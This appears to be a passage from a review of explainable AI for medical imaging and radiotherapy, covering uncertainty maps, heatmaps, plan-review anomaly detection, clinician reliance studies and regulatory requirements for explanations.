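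For all three entropy measures in the throat tumour study, the uncertain voxels lay mainly along the edge of the predicted outline. *Deep ensemble optimized models for probabilistic CTV breast segmentation* (2026) combined four networks that outline the target area in the breast. The volume between the outline common to all four and the widest outline averaged 123 cubic centimetres. Most of the uncertainty was at the upper and lower borders, where experts also tend to disagree.

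Networks are uncertain at the same borders that experts find difficult, which is reassuring. But most small contouring errors are at the edge, so a plain band drawn around any outline would contain many of them without any uncertainty calculation. A fair test would check whether the uncertainty map finds errors better than such a band, much as Qiu compared heatmaps with displaced boxes. A missed lymph node far from the outline is a more dangerous error, and the map would show little uncertainty there if every network gave the node a probability near zero.

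An oncologist may also look less carefully at the dark areas. *Uncertainty quantification of U‐Net based segmentation tool using conformal prediction* (2026) warns that clinicians who review AI contours can accept wrong suggestions instead of using their own judgment. It also points out that the overlap scores hospitals use to test contouring software don't show where the network is confident.

A three-millimetre error in an outline matters more where the dose falls steeply between a tumour and the spinal cord than where the dose is flat. Only 13% of the studies in Wahid and colleagues' review used dose information, so the literature has much more evidence on where outlines are uncertain than on where that uncertainty could harm a patient.

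### Predicted doses

Dose-prediction networks learn from past plans how a patient's anatomy relates to the dose that planners achieved. Other software then searches for beam settings that produce a dose close to the predicted one. If the network predicts a high dose to a salivary gland, the planner wants to know whether the anatomy makes this unavoidable or whether the training data included few similar patients.

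Some networks have built-in components that might help explain their output. In *Attention‐aware 3D U‐Net convolutional neural network*, Osman and Tamam (2022) developed a network on 340 head and neck plans, using attention gates to strengthen some image features and weaken others. The gates are part of the computation, but a high gate value, like a high attention weight on a tissue slide, doesn't show how much a region changed the output.

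A better check is for the planner to calculate a real plan. If that plan spares the gland more than the network predicted, the prediction was too pessimistic. A network trained on mediocre plans will predict mediocre doses, and this is harder to notice because a planner who matches them may stop looking for a better plan.

### A warning system for unusual plans

In plan checking, the physicist has something definite to inspect. In *Evaluation of an interpretable deep-learning model for the automated plan review*, Fan, Shang and colleagues (2026) describe a warning system they built for intensity-modulated plans, which vary the strength of the radiation across each beam. Ordinary software at their Beijing hospital already catches plans that break the rules, so the new system looks for plans that follow the guidelines but have odd settings, such as two beams very close together.

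The dataset had 576 plans from 2016 to 2022 (the abstract gives 600), of which 18 were anomalous. The researchers described each plan with 30 numbers, including the angle of each beam, the positions of the metal blocks that shape it, the number of segments in each intensity-modulated beam, and its monitor units, a measure of the machine's output. An autoencoder learned to compress and reconstruct normal plans. It reconstructs unusual plans badly, so the reconstruction error $S$ serves as an anomaly score.

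To explain a warning, the method replaces one setting at a time with its average $\mu_i$ from normal plans and recomputes the score:

$$\Delta S_i = S(x) - S(x \text{ with } x_i = \mu_i)$$

If the score falls from 0.9 to 0.3 when the first beam's monitor units are replaced with the average value, that setting is assigned the difference, 0.6, and goes near the top of the physicist's list. The calculation measures the model's response directly, so it is faithful for changes to a single setting. It is less helpful when the problem is a combination of settings. If two beams are too close together, the list might include both angles without showing that the problem is the gap between them.

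The autoencoder had an AUROC of 0.98. With a threshold chosen to catch every anomalous plan, it also flagged 10% of the normal ones, and 61% of the plans it flagged were anomalous. The other five detectors flagged between 20% and 79% of normal plans.

A clinic should expect worse results than these. A system that misses one anomalous plan in ten would still have a 15% chance of catching all 18 ($0.9^{18}$). Anomalous plans were also far more common in the test data than in a clinic, where Fan and colleagues say they may occur once in several hundred plans. At one in 300, flagging 10% of normal plans would produce about 30 false alarms for every correct one. A good explanation would then mainly help staff dismiss false alarms quickly.

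Fan and colleagues validated the explanations by comparing them with two other methods. One applied SHAP to the same autoencoder, and the other explained a different detector, which had flagged 76% of normal plans. All three methods ranked the same five settings highest on average: the number of segments in both intensity-modulated beams and the monitor units of three beams. The agreement with the different detector's explanations suggests these settings are unusual in the anomalous plans, but it is weak evidence about what the autoencoder relied on. They also didn't test whether physicists found problems faster with the list.

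### Forecasting a dry mouth

Radiation for head and neck cancer often damages the salivary glands and leaves patients with a dry mouth. Conventional risk formulas reduce the dose in each gland to an average. *Three-Dimensional Deep Learning Normal Tissue Complication Probability Model to Predict Late Xerostomia* (Chu, de Vette and colleagues, 2024) describes a network that instead uses the full three-dimensional dose, along with the CT scan and the outlines of the organs, all aligned point by point. The network also receives the patient's age, sex and dryness before treatment, and predicts whether the patient will report moderate or severe dryness 12 months after treatment.

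The researchers trained it on 759 patients from Groningen and compared it with a simple formula based on earlier dryness and average gland doses.

| Test patients | Number | Network's AUROC | Simple formula's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groningen | 138 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Houston | 311 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Houston, after retraining on 100 patients there | 211 | 0.66 | 0.64 |

Only the difference in Groningen was statistically significant.

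Grad-CAM++ heatmaps highlighted the salivary glands in the vast majority of patients. The brightest area was often the part of the parotid gland just behind the jawbone. Earlier research had found that this region holds most of the gland's stem cells and that the dose there is critical for saliva production. The heatmaps matched these findings even though the network was given no information about stem cells.

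The highlighting of the glands as a whole is less impressive, because their outlines were part of the input. Chu and colleagues gave voxels in the salivary glands a value of 1 and those in the mouth cavity and cheek lining a value of 0.1, which worked best during tuning. The stem-cell region had no outline of its own, but the paper describes only a resemblance between it and the highlighted area, which is weaker evidence than a measured overlap.

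The researchers also tested which inputs the network needed. Replacing the dose with zeros lowered the AUROC in Groningen from 0.79 to 0.64, while removing the scan, the outlines or the clinical data lowered it only to 0.78. The network therefore relied on the dose in Groningen, but this doesn't show that it relied on the dose to the stem-cell region. In Houston, the dose added nothing to the original network's performance, but it became useful after retraining on Houston patients.

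A network can therefore have biologically sensible heatmaps at one hospital and fail to benefit from dose data at another. Patients at the two hospitals rated dryness on different scales, and 81% of the training scans used a contrast agent, compared with none in Houston. Tumours of the larynx made up 45% of the training cases, but no Houston patient had one.

For patients with laryngeal cancer, the heatmaps more often highlighted the high-dose area in the larynx, which isn't a salivary gland. One possible reason is that this area shows the network where the tumour is, which is related to how much radiation reached the glands. This clue would not have helped in Houston, where 90% of the patients had cancer in the middle part of the throat.

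The simple formula also needs no separate explanation, because a doctor can read from it how much each gland's dose adds to the risk. Luo, Tseng and colleagues (2019), in *Balancing accuracy and interpretability of machine learning approaches*, wrote that black-box models generally predict outcomes better than readable ones. More recent evidence is mixed. Butterworth, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Current status and future directions of multimodal deep learning*, reviewed ten head and neck studies, only five of which tested their models on outside patients. In those tests, deep networks did better than simple formulas for swallowing problems (0.74 against 0.63), about equally well for death of the jawbone (0.66 against 0.64), and slightly worse for food or liquid entering the airway (0.68 against 0.72). Butterworth and colleagues consider none of the models ready for routine use.

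### Why it is hard to blame one region

Planners aim for a fairly uniform dose in the tumour. The dose around it depends on the patient's shape, the tumour's location and the treatment technique, as *Multiple comparisons permutation test for image based data mining in radiotherapy* explains. Neighbouring regions therefore tend to receive high or low doses together.

Suppose that in every training patient, region B receives exactly half the dose of region A. Only A causes the side effect. With doses $d_A$ and $d_B$ in gray, the unit of radiation dose, a network could learn either of these formulas:

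$$z = 0.1\,d_A \qquad \text{or} \qquad z = 0.2\,d_B$$

For a patient with 40 gray in A and 20 in B, both formulas give a score of 4. They agree for every patient in the training data, so we can't distinguish them by accuracy. A faithful heatmap would highlight A for the first formula and B for the second.

This matters much more when a planner uses the heatmap to decide which region to spare than when the hospital only wants a forecast for similar patients. Suppose a new plan lowers the dose in A to 10 gray and leaves B at 20. The first formula now gives 1, but the second still gives 4, so a planner relying on the second might turn down a plan that helps. Fidelity is not enough here, because the planner needs to know what causes the damage. Butterworth and colleagues warn that plausible-looking heatmaps may reflect this kind of confounding.

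de Vette, Neh and colleagues (2025), in *Deep learning NTCP model for late dysphagia after radiotherapy*, raise a related problem with their own heatmaps. Their network predicts swallowing problems, and its heatmaps highlighted the mouth cavity and the upper throat muscle most strongly. The researchers note that these maps don't show how changing the dose in a highlighted area would change the prediction. They propose raising or lowering the dose in one region at a time and rerunning the network.

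Heising's doctoral thesis, *From black box to white coat* (2026), tried a form of counterfactual explanation by varying the size of a tumour until a detection model's output changed. It calls such "what-if" explanations promising, but concludes that current explanation methods don't meet radiotherapy's safety requirements.

Changing the dose in only one region can create a pattern that no machine could deliver, since beams pass through other tissue to reach it. Comparing two real plans for the same patient avoids this. But neither approach fixes the problem with the two formulas. A network that has learned the second formula will predict no benefit from sparing A, and the explanation will accurately reflect that mistake.

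*Radiation Pneumonitis in Thoracic Cancer Patients* (Palma, Monti and colleagues, 2021) studied lung inflammation in 382 patients from four treatment groups. In the lymphoma patients, whose beams came mostly from the front and back, doses throughout the heart and lungs rose and fell together. These correlations were weaker in patients who had received proton or intensity-modulated treatment. Combining all four groups made it easier to separate the effects of dose to different regions.

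Palma and colleagues used voxel-based analysis, which needs no neural network. They stretched every patient's scan to fit a common anatomy, then compared the doses at each point between patients with and without inflammation. They linked inflammation to higher doses in the lower lungs and parts of the heart. Patients who developed it had received about 13 gray more in the lung region and 8 gray more in the heart region, after adjustment for the size of each session's dose.

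Even this is a correlation. *Review and recommendations on deformable image registration uncertainties for radiotherapy applications* treats such regions as hypotheses that researchers should test on patients from other hospitals before turning them into dose limits. The bright spot in the parotid gland should also be treated as a hypothesis. Earlier stem-cell research supported it, but a new highlighted region without such support would need that test before a planner moved dose from it into other tissue.

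## Do explanations help clinicians make better decisions?

A sound test of whether an explanation is useful has at least three conditions: clinicians working alone, with the model's prediction, and with both the prediction and an explanation. Without the second condition, a rise in accuracy could be due entirely to the prediction.

The test also needs cases that the model gets wrong, because an explanation can raise average accuracy just by persuading people to follow the model more often. Suppose the model is right in a share $p$ of cases, and clinicians' accuracy is $a$ when it is right and $b$ when it is wrong. Their overall accuracy is

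$$p\,a + (1-p)\,b$$

Suppose a persuasive explanation raises $a$ from 90% to 95% and lowers $b$ from 40% to 30%. If the model is right 90% of the time, overall accuracy rises from 85% to 88.5%. If it is right only half the time, overall accuracy falls from 65% to 62.5%. A study that used only correct predictions would report a five-point gain and miss the harm.

### Trust, reliance and appropriate reliance

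Many studies ask clinicians whether they trust a model, but the answer doesn't show what they do with its advice. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, treat trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour, meaning how far the model influences a person's answer. Their clinicians estimated the age of a fetus from an ultrasound image, so the researchers could measure reliance by the "weight of advice":

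$$W = \frac{g_1 - g_2}{g_1 - m}$$

Here $g_1$ is the clinician's estimate before seeing the model's estimate $m$, and $g_2$ is the clinician's estimate afterwards. If a sonographer first estimates 180 days, the model's estimate is 190 and the sonographer then changes theirs to 186, $W$ is 0.6 because the sonographer moved 60% of the way to the model's estimate.

Whether the change was justified depends on the true age. If the fetus is 200 days old, the model's estimate was closer than the sonographer's first one, so moving towards it was appropriate reliance. If the true age is 182 days, the model's estimate was further off, so the same move was over-reliance. Staying at 180 days when the true age is 200 would be under-reliance.

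This definition depends on hindsight. A sonographer who knows that the model is usually better has a good reason to move towards it, but still counts as over-reliant whenever the model is worse. And if the model beats a sonographer's first estimate in 80% of cases, always moving towards the model counts as appropriate 80% of the time, even though it takes no judgment.

For a diagnosis that is either right or wrong, over-reliance means accepting a wrong answer from the model. Some clinicians would have made the same mistake alone, which is another reason for studies to include a condition without AI.

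### Heatmaps that exposed a biased model

Malcom and Smith, in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, describe a 2023 University of Michigan trial that had all three conditions and deliberately included bad predictions. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The participants reviewed descriptions and chest X-rays of real patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause.

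According to The Hospitalist, each clinician first assessed two patients without AI, then six with AI and one with advice from a hypothetical colleague. Three of the six AI cases used predictions from a standard model, and the other three used predictions from a model that the team had deliberately biased, for example to predict pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heatmaps.

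Without AI, clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how much their accuracy changed, in percentage points.

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased model, the heatmaps recovered about two points of the lost accuracy, which was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval ran from a further loss of 2.7 points to a recovery of 7.2. Even a 7.2-point recovery would have left clinicians less accurate than they were with no AI.

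Poor fidelity doesn't explain this failure, because the heatmaps for the age-biased model showed that it was using irrelevant signs of age, such as low bone density. In an example from Michigan Engineering, some clinicians diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it, even though the heatmap clearly highlighted features outside the lungs.

The participants were not radiologists, who might have noticed more easily that a heatmap highlighted bone instead of lung. The cases without AI always came first, so practice or fatigue could have affected the comparison with the baseline, but neither would explain the lack of a clear difference between the two randomised groups.

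### Boxes and example images

A 2022 experiment led from Johns Hopkins University compared two other kinds of explanation. The participants were 220 US physicians, most of them still in training. Of the 220, 132 were radiologists and the rest worked in internal or emergency medicine. Each read eight chest X-rays with advice from a fictional AI system, which was right about six and wrong about two.

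Some physicians, chosen at random, saw boxes around the areas that supposedly led to the advice. The others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested diagnosis and a note that the system had found it similar to the patient's.

| | Boxes | Example images |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the advice was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Accuracy when the advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Time spent on right advice | 19.0 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
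| Time spent on wrong advice | 19.6 seconds | 23.5 seconds |

Boxes were significantly better when the advice was right. They were slightly worse when it was wrong, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

More worryingly, about three-quarters of the diagnoses were wrong when the advice was wrong. Nobody gave a diagnosis without AI advice, so the experiment can't show exactly how many of these errors were due to over-reliance, but comparing diagnoses of the same X-ray with right and wrong advice suggests that many were. For one patient with a collapsed left lung, 74 of 77 physicians gave the correct diagnosis when the advice was right and came with a box. When the advice was pneumonia, again with a box, only 4 of 19 were correct.

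Three radiologists drew the boxes and picked the example images, so the experiment didn't test the fidelity of any model's explanations. An expert's box also reveals part of the answer. When physicians received correct advice about a patient with a broken rib, their accuracy was 64% with a box and 46% with an example image. The box showed them which rib to look at, which another patient's X-ray can't do and a coarse heatmap from a real model might not do.

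The researchers also measured "simple trust", how quickly a physician's diagnosis moved towards the advice. This trust was higher with boxes, whether the advice was right or wrong. Boxes may therefore have helped partly because physicians checked the advice less, which would be dangerous with a less accurate system. Physicians did not rate advice with boxes as significantly more useful, and they were not significantly more confident in their diagnoses.

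The system also displayed a confidence level, which the researchers set at random between 65% and 94%. When the advice was right, radiologists did better with boxes than with example images only if the displayed confidence was low, while other physicians did so only if it was high. The best format may therefore depend on who is reading the image. The experiment had no group that saw advice without an explanation, so it can't show whether either format was better than advice alone.

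### Neurosurgeons and a heatmap chosen for its fidelity

Jin, Fatehi and colleagues did include that condition in *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*. They asked 35 Canadian neurosurgeons, 21 of them residents, to classify gliomas, a type of brain tumour, on 25 MRI scans as either glioblastoma, the most aggressive form, or lower-grade. The model classified 22 of the 25 correctly. The researchers had compared 16 heatmap methods and chosen SmoothGrad because it reflected this model's computation most faithfully.

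For each scan, the surgeons gave their own answer, then saw the model's prediction, then saw the heatmap. They could change their answer after each step. The last two columns of the table follow from the paper's counts of individual decisions.

| | All scans | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon alone | 82.5% | 86.0% | 56.2% |
| With the prediction | 87.7% | 91.3% | 47.2% |
| With the prediction and heatmap | 88.5% | 91.9% | 48.3% |

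Seeing the model's prediction made surgeons more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong. If the heatmap had helped them recognise the model's errors, their accuracy on the scans the model got wrong should have returned to 56% or higher. Correct decisions on those scans rose only from 42 to 43 out of 89 (48%). Overall, surgeons changed 13 of 759 decisions after seeing the heatmap, nine to the right answer and four to the wrong one. Their final accuracy was not significantly higher than the model's 88.0%.

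The study's design may have hidden some benefit from the heatmaps. Surgeons had already answered twice before they saw one, and may have been reluctant to change their minds again. The model was also wrong about only three scans, so the result might have been different with another three.

The surgeons' comments suggest why the heatmaps changed so little. One wondered whether a highlighted area was dead tissue in the middle of the tumour, but a larger area of dead tissue elsewhere was not highlighted. Another asked why areas outside the tumour were highlighted.

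The surgeons rated how closely each heatmap matched their own judgment, giving an average of 6.1 out of 10. One heatmap for a correct prediction scored 3.1, while one for an incorrect prediction scored 6.7, although the researchers are unsure of that scan's correct label.

Twenty-three of the 35 surgeons asked for an explanation on fewer than 30% of the scans, and seven asked on more than 70%. The surgeons asked more often when they disagreed with the model. Their average trust in the model rose from 5.3 to 6.7 out of 10 when they saw its accuracy figures, then stayed about the same (6.6) after they had used it with heatmaps.

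### One explanation, ten different responses

Averages can hide large differences between clinicians. In Nicolson and colleagues' study, nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar estimated the age of fetuses by eye from ultrasound images of the head. Sonographers normally estimate age by measuring the fetus, and they are not trained to do it by eye. The participants assessed 65 images in each of three stages, at least a day apart. In the last stage, they saw prototype explanations, which compared parts of the ultrasound image with parts of training images.

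Participants' average error was 23.5 days when they worked alone, 15.7 days with the model's estimate and 14.3 days with explanations as well. The improvement from adding explanations was not significant. The model's average error was 9.4 days, so participants would have done better on average by copying its estimates. The share of estimates that counted as appropriate reliance rose from 65.8% to 69.2%, but this increase was also not significant.

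Six participants improved when they saw the explanations and four got worse. The table lists some of the changes and what the participants wrote.

| Change in average error | Participant's comment |
|---|---|
| −7.1 days | Seeing which area the model used improved trust and understanding |
| −7.1 days | The model predicted where to look, but was sometimes "completely off" |
| −0.2 days | The heatmaps and boxes often seemed unrelated to the image |
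| +0.4 days | Proof that the model is accurate would be explanation enough |
| +4.4 days | Lost interest in the model's opinion and did not reveal its predictions |
| +4.6 days | It was interesting to see how the AI reached its answer |

Some of this variation is probably chance, and participants also had more practice by the third stage. But some of the changes were large. After seeing explanations, one participant went from agreeing with the model on 49% of images to 98%, while another went from 97% to 69%.

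People who said the explanations helped tended to be the ones who improved, but nothing the researchers asked about beforehand, such as age, experience or opinions on AI, predicted who those people would be. A hospital therefore couldn't use these characteristics to decide which staff should see explanations.

Trust also did not track performance. In the last stage, participants became slightly more confident in their own estimates, but their trust in the model did not change significantly and, if anything, fell. By the end of the study, they were less comfortable using machine learning for this task in their own practice (3.5 out of 5, down from 4.3).

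### What clinicians prefer

Studies of preference are easier to run because they need no correct answers or control group. In *Do explainable AI (XAI) methods improve the acceptance of AI* (2025), Manz, Bäcker and colleagues showed 15 pathologists in Augsburg five kinds of heatmap for a model that grades prostate cancer. The pathologists completed 44 evaluations of ten slides. They ranked Grad-CAM++ first in 66% of the evaluations, and preferred methods that highlight broad areas to those that mark scattered pixels. In 29 of the 44 evaluations, they agreed that the explanations were helpful.

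The researchers chose slides that the model generally graded correctly, and they didn't measure whether the pathologists graded any better. The study therefore can't show whether heatmaps would help a pathologist catch a mistake. The researchers also found that one of the two Grad-CAM displays had been inverted, so it highlighted the wrong areas. Grad-CAM still came second. The pathologists could also see the correct display, and most preferred it, but a method can evidently rank well even when one of its displays is wrong.

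Colour caused trouble too. Pathologists associated red with malignant tissue, while the heatmaps used it for the areas that mattered most to the model.

Heatmaps were rated much worse when people could compare them with other formats. Wagner and Schlippe (2026), in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, surveyed 33 people, mostly physicians with some medical students, about explanations for chest X-rays. Participants rated a box combined with a written report 4.18 out of 5 for understandability, compared with 3.24 for no explanation and 2.73 for a heatmap. They also thought heatmaps would slow them down.

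The survey included one correct and one incorrect AI diagnosis for each format, and participants trusted the incorrect ones half the time. Even with their favourite format, the box and report, 32% of their diagnoses were wrong and another 20% were partly wrong. Heatmaps led to the most wrong diagnoses, but with only two AI diagnoses per format, differences between the X-rays could account for this.

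Specialists can also find a heatmap too vague even when the model predicts well. In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy*, Abbaspour Onari, Magister and colleagues (2025) combined two networks to detect a group of inherited muscle diseases on MRI. This improved the predictions, but the evaluation, which included seven radiologists, found that the heatmaps still lacked anatomical precision and clinical usefulness.

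### What the wider evidence shows

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Thirty-three had ten or fewer clinicians. The reviewers rated only eight studies as having a low risk of bias, partly because that rating required at least 20 clinicians. The table covers studies that measured each outcome directly.

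| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Clinical usefulness, mostly as rated by clinicians | 22 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Safety when the AI is wrong | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The 23 positive results for decisions probably overstate what explanations add. Ud Din and colleagues cite the neurosurgeons' improvement from 82.5% to 88.5% as an example of a positive effect, but the prediction alone accounted for 5.2 of those 6 points. Any study that only compared clinicians working alone with clinicians given both a prediction and an explanation cannot separate the effects of the two.

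Heatmaps and other attribution methods appeared in 37 of the studies. In the low-risk studies among these, clinicians often rated the methods well in surveys, but tests of their decisions gave much less favourable results. Besides the neurosurgeon study, the review describes an emergency department trial in which 45 physicians saw predictions and Grad-CAM heatmaps during routine work and did not change their diagnoses. In a breast cancer study with 28 clinicians, more detailed explanations lowered accuracy compared with the simplest display.

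Explanations based on examples or concepts did better in the review, but the evidence for them is weak. The strongest study of examples compared counterfactual images with heatmaps among 118 people. The counterfactuals did better on understanding, trust and satisfaction, but the participants were not experts. In a study that showed similar cases to 16 clinicians, accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. Neither the prototypes in Nicolson and colleagues' study nor the example images in the Johns Hopkins experiment showed a clear advantage, so examples don't seem to help consistently.

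In the largest study of concept explanations, 46 clinicians at six hospitals judged explanations of fetal ultrasound images useful in about three-quarters of cases. The study again measured opinions rather than whether decisions improved. On prostate MRI, ten radiologists gave heatmaps poor ratings, while seven radiologists in another study scored scans more accurately with interactive concept explanations. The two studies had different designs, so the type of explanation may not be the only reason for the difference.

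None of the 51 studies followed clinicians over time to see whether they learned when to rely on a model, and the reviewers found almost no evidence on whether explanations benefit patients.

### Why preference and performance diverge

Clinicians usually rate explanations on cases where the model is right. In these cases, an explanation tends to agree with what they already see, and it can make the tool pleasant to use without changing any decision. Over-reliance causes harm only when the model is wrong, and just six of the 51 studies tested safety directly.

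An explanation that is easy to understand can also discourage checking. In the Johns Hopkins experiment, boxes led physicians to accept advice faster whether or not it was right. Written reasons can have a similar effect, since doctors in an earlier experiment liked them best but did worse with them when the AI was wrong.

Clinicians can also overestimate how well they understand AI outputs, as 27 ophthalmologists often did in a study cited by Ud Din and colleagues. In an eye-tracking study they also cite, physicians paid no more attention to explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe than when it was safe. Nicolson and colleagues' participants seem to have been better at judging what helped them, but there were only ten.

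Many explanations may not contain the information a clinician needs. Chapagai and colleagues found that heatmaps added almost nothing beyond the model's confidence for detecting errors, so a doctor who studied one carefully would learn little more about whether the model was wrong. The Michigan heatmaps did contain a clue, but to use it a clinician had to notice that the highlighted area was bone, realise that bone density is not a sign of pneumonia, and then reject the prediction instead of just ignoring the heatmap.

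Some researchers have tried to build that kind of checking into the display. The only two positive safety results in the review came from such designs. One showed clinicians evidence for and against a diagnosis, and the other gave them similar past cases to compare instead of an overlay. The studies had only 10 and 16 clinicians, so larger trials are needed to test whether these designs reduce over-reliance and to measure how much time the extra thinking takes.

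## Should explanations be required before clinical use?

Regulators and hospitals have to decide whether to allow a model that comes without an explanation. Researchers disagree about this partly because they mean different things by "explanation". Some mean an account of one patient's result, others a model that people can read directly, and others any evidence about how the model behaves.

### Validation instead of explanation

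Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, argue that current methods can't justify a decision about an individual patient. A heatmap may highlight part of a lung, but the doctor still has to judge whether the model responded to something sensible there, and people tend to assume that it did. The explanation is also a second computation that can go wrong, and its error rate is usually unknown. Ghassemi and colleagues would rather developers validated models thoroughly, inside and outside the hospitals that supplied the training data. They still consider explanations useful to developers looking for faults in a model as a whole.

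Medicine already accepts some treatments without a full explanation of how they work. Doctors prescribed paracetamol for decades without fully understanding how it relieves pain, because trials and experience showed that it did.

Validation finds only the failures that its test cases bring out. The two-hospital pneumonia model and the best metastasis model in the HIPPO study both had weaknesses that ordinary test images didn't reveal. Researchers found these weaknesses by testing at another hospital and by cutting tumours out of slides, not by looking at one patient's heatmap. These cases are a reason to broaden validation, but they give little support for showing every doctor a heatmap.

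A bigger problem is that much of this validation never happens. *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging* (Fotopoulos, 2026) cites a review of more than 900 AI devices that the FDA had allowed onto the US market. Of the 717 radiology devices among them, only 33 (5%) had prospective testing and 56 (8%) had tests that included a human user. A regulator that accepted this level of testing without requiring explanations would have neither safeguard.

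### Readable models from the start

Rudin (2019) also distrusts post hoc explanations but concludes that high-stakes decisions should be made with interpretable models instead of black boxes that are explained afterwards. A separate explanation can't match the model in every case, because if it did, it could replace the model. If a simple formula reproduces a network's answers for 90% of patients, for example, then for the other 10% it explains answers the network didn't give.

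Rudin also rejects the idea that readable models are necessarily less accurate, especially when the data consist of meaningful measurements such as age or blood pressure. Rudin suggests banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when a readable model performs as well or, more mildly, requiring anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task.

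For medical images, Rudin's rule depends largely on whether a readable model can match the accuracy of an ordinary network. The mammography prototype network, which Rudin helped to develop, and the knee X-ray bottleneck did so, but the additive slide model and the retinal bottleneck were often less accurate. The rule would therefore favour a readable model for grading knees. It would apply much less strongly to predicting a gene mutation, because nobody knows which tissue features such a model should use.

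Leakage in bottleneck models shows that a readable design can also mislead. The milder suggestion avoids most of these objections. It would show a hospital how much accuracy it gains by accepting a black box, although someone would have to pay experts to label the findings.

### More evidence where the risk is higher

In their recommendations for pathology, Innani and colleagues don't think explanations are always necessary, but they consider them valuable when a tool is new, the decision is serious or a regulator is reviewing the product. An outline of cell nuclei needs less explanation than a prediction of treatment response, because a pathologist can inspect the outline directly.

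They choose methods to suit the question. Two methods in the table are new here. RISE hides many random parts of an image and averages the effects, and a trust score measures how close a case is to labelled training cases.

| Question | Suggested methods include | Recommended checks or precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Where did the model focus? | Grad-CAM, attention maps; LIME or RISE for closed commercial models | Compare with experts' outlines, scanners and hospitals |
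| How much did each feature contribute? | LRP, integrated gradients; SHAP for measurements such as cell counts | Insertion and deletion tests, or retraining |
| Does this region influence the prediction? | Occlusion, RISE | Use realistic changes, such as blurring, instead of black squares |
| Why this answer, in clinical terms? | Concepts, prototypes, counterfactuals | Compare concept regions with experts' annotations |
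| What would change the answer? | Counterfactuals, prototypes, trust scores | Set similarity cutoffs for each hospital and scanner |

A model's answer for a slide may be doubtful for three reasons. The slide may be close to the decision boundary, so that a small change would reverse the answer. It may resemble training slides with conflicting labels, or it may not resemble any training slide. A pathologist should review all three kinds of case, but a counterfactual image is suited only to detecting the first.

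Innani and colleagues also want regulators to ask for more evidence as a tool's risk rises. They say a heatmap inspected by eye may be enough for a low-risk tool, such as one that pre-screens slides. A moderate-risk tool should have numerical attributions and fidelity tests, and a high-risk tool should have results from several methods, tested across hospitals. They recommend reporting at least one gradient method and one perturbation method, and describing where the two disagree.

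This is more practical than a single rule for all medical AI, but the lowest level seems too lenient. If no pathologist reviews the slides that a pre-screening tool sets aside, there is no second check for missed cancers. An untested heatmap wouldn't help much, because attention maps often fail deletion tests. It would be more useful to know how many cancers the tool misses.

Current research falls well short of the higher levels. Innani and colleagues surveyed more than 100 pathology studies and report that only a few combined tests of whether the highlighted regions affected the prediction, whether the model had learned the clinical concepts, and whether the explanations held up at other sites. They also note that the more faithful methods can take hours per slide, which pushes researchers towards quick heatmaps.

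### What expert bodies and the FDA ask for

The European Society for Medical Oncology (ESMO) asked 37 experts whether AI-based biomarkers, such as a mutation predicted from a tissue slide, should have to be explainable before clinical use. It used the Delphi method, in which a panel answers in several rounds and sees the group's views between rounds. According to Innani and colleagues, the panel required three things: a sound ground truth to compare the model with, good performance, and evidence that the performance generalises. It recommended explainability but did not require it.

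A pathologist can't check a predicted mutation by eye, but a laboratory can test for it, so developers can measure the model's errors even if no expert can say where a heatmap should be bright. There is no such laboratory test for a model that predicts whether a drug will work, so its developers need outcomes from treated patients. As Innani and colleagues describe the panel's reasoning, a reproducible tool validated in clinical trials can be fit for use without an account of how it reached each prediction.

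The FDA's *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices: Guiding Principles* (2024), written with the Canadian and British regulators, also focuses more on disclosure than on explaining individual cases. Its non-binding principles advise makers to tell users about a device's intended use, development and performance, and to describe how it reaches a result when that information is available. Innani and colleagues report that neither the FDA nor the European rules for CE marking, which a device needs before sale in the EU, specify what evidence about explanations is sufficient. Developers and reviewers therefore don't know what evidence a submission should contain.

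The scorecard that Lago and colleagues designed at the FDA could help with this. It has two parts. The descriptive part covers:

- the name and type of the explanation method, with the software version
- the intended audience, the task and the model being explained
- known limitations, including conditions in which the method fails
- how the developers validated the explanations, including any user studies

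The quantitative part of the card reports results for consistency, plausibility, fidelity and usefulness. A buyer reading the card for a pneumothorax detector's heatmap could learn that the map is meant for emergency doctors and often misses small air pockets. The buyer could also see how much the detector's score drops when the highlighted area is covered.

The card is a research proposal that manufacturers don't have to complete, and the article carries a disclaimer that it doesn't represent FDA policy. Lago and colleagues kept human evaluation to a minimum to reduce the burden on manufacturers and regulators, which was heavier under an earlier set of guidelines that involved people in most of its measures. But a manufacturer could complete much of the card using measures that give favourable results. For example, structural similarity can give noisy heatmaps a good result on a randomisation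 test. Lago and colleagues want the card to explain what each criterion means and how much weight it deserves, which would make this easier to notice but wouldn't prevent it.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act's transparency rules for "high-risk" systems, a category that includes many medical devices, concern whether people can interpret and use the output. The Act does not require every medical model to explain its reasoning, although people often claim that it does.

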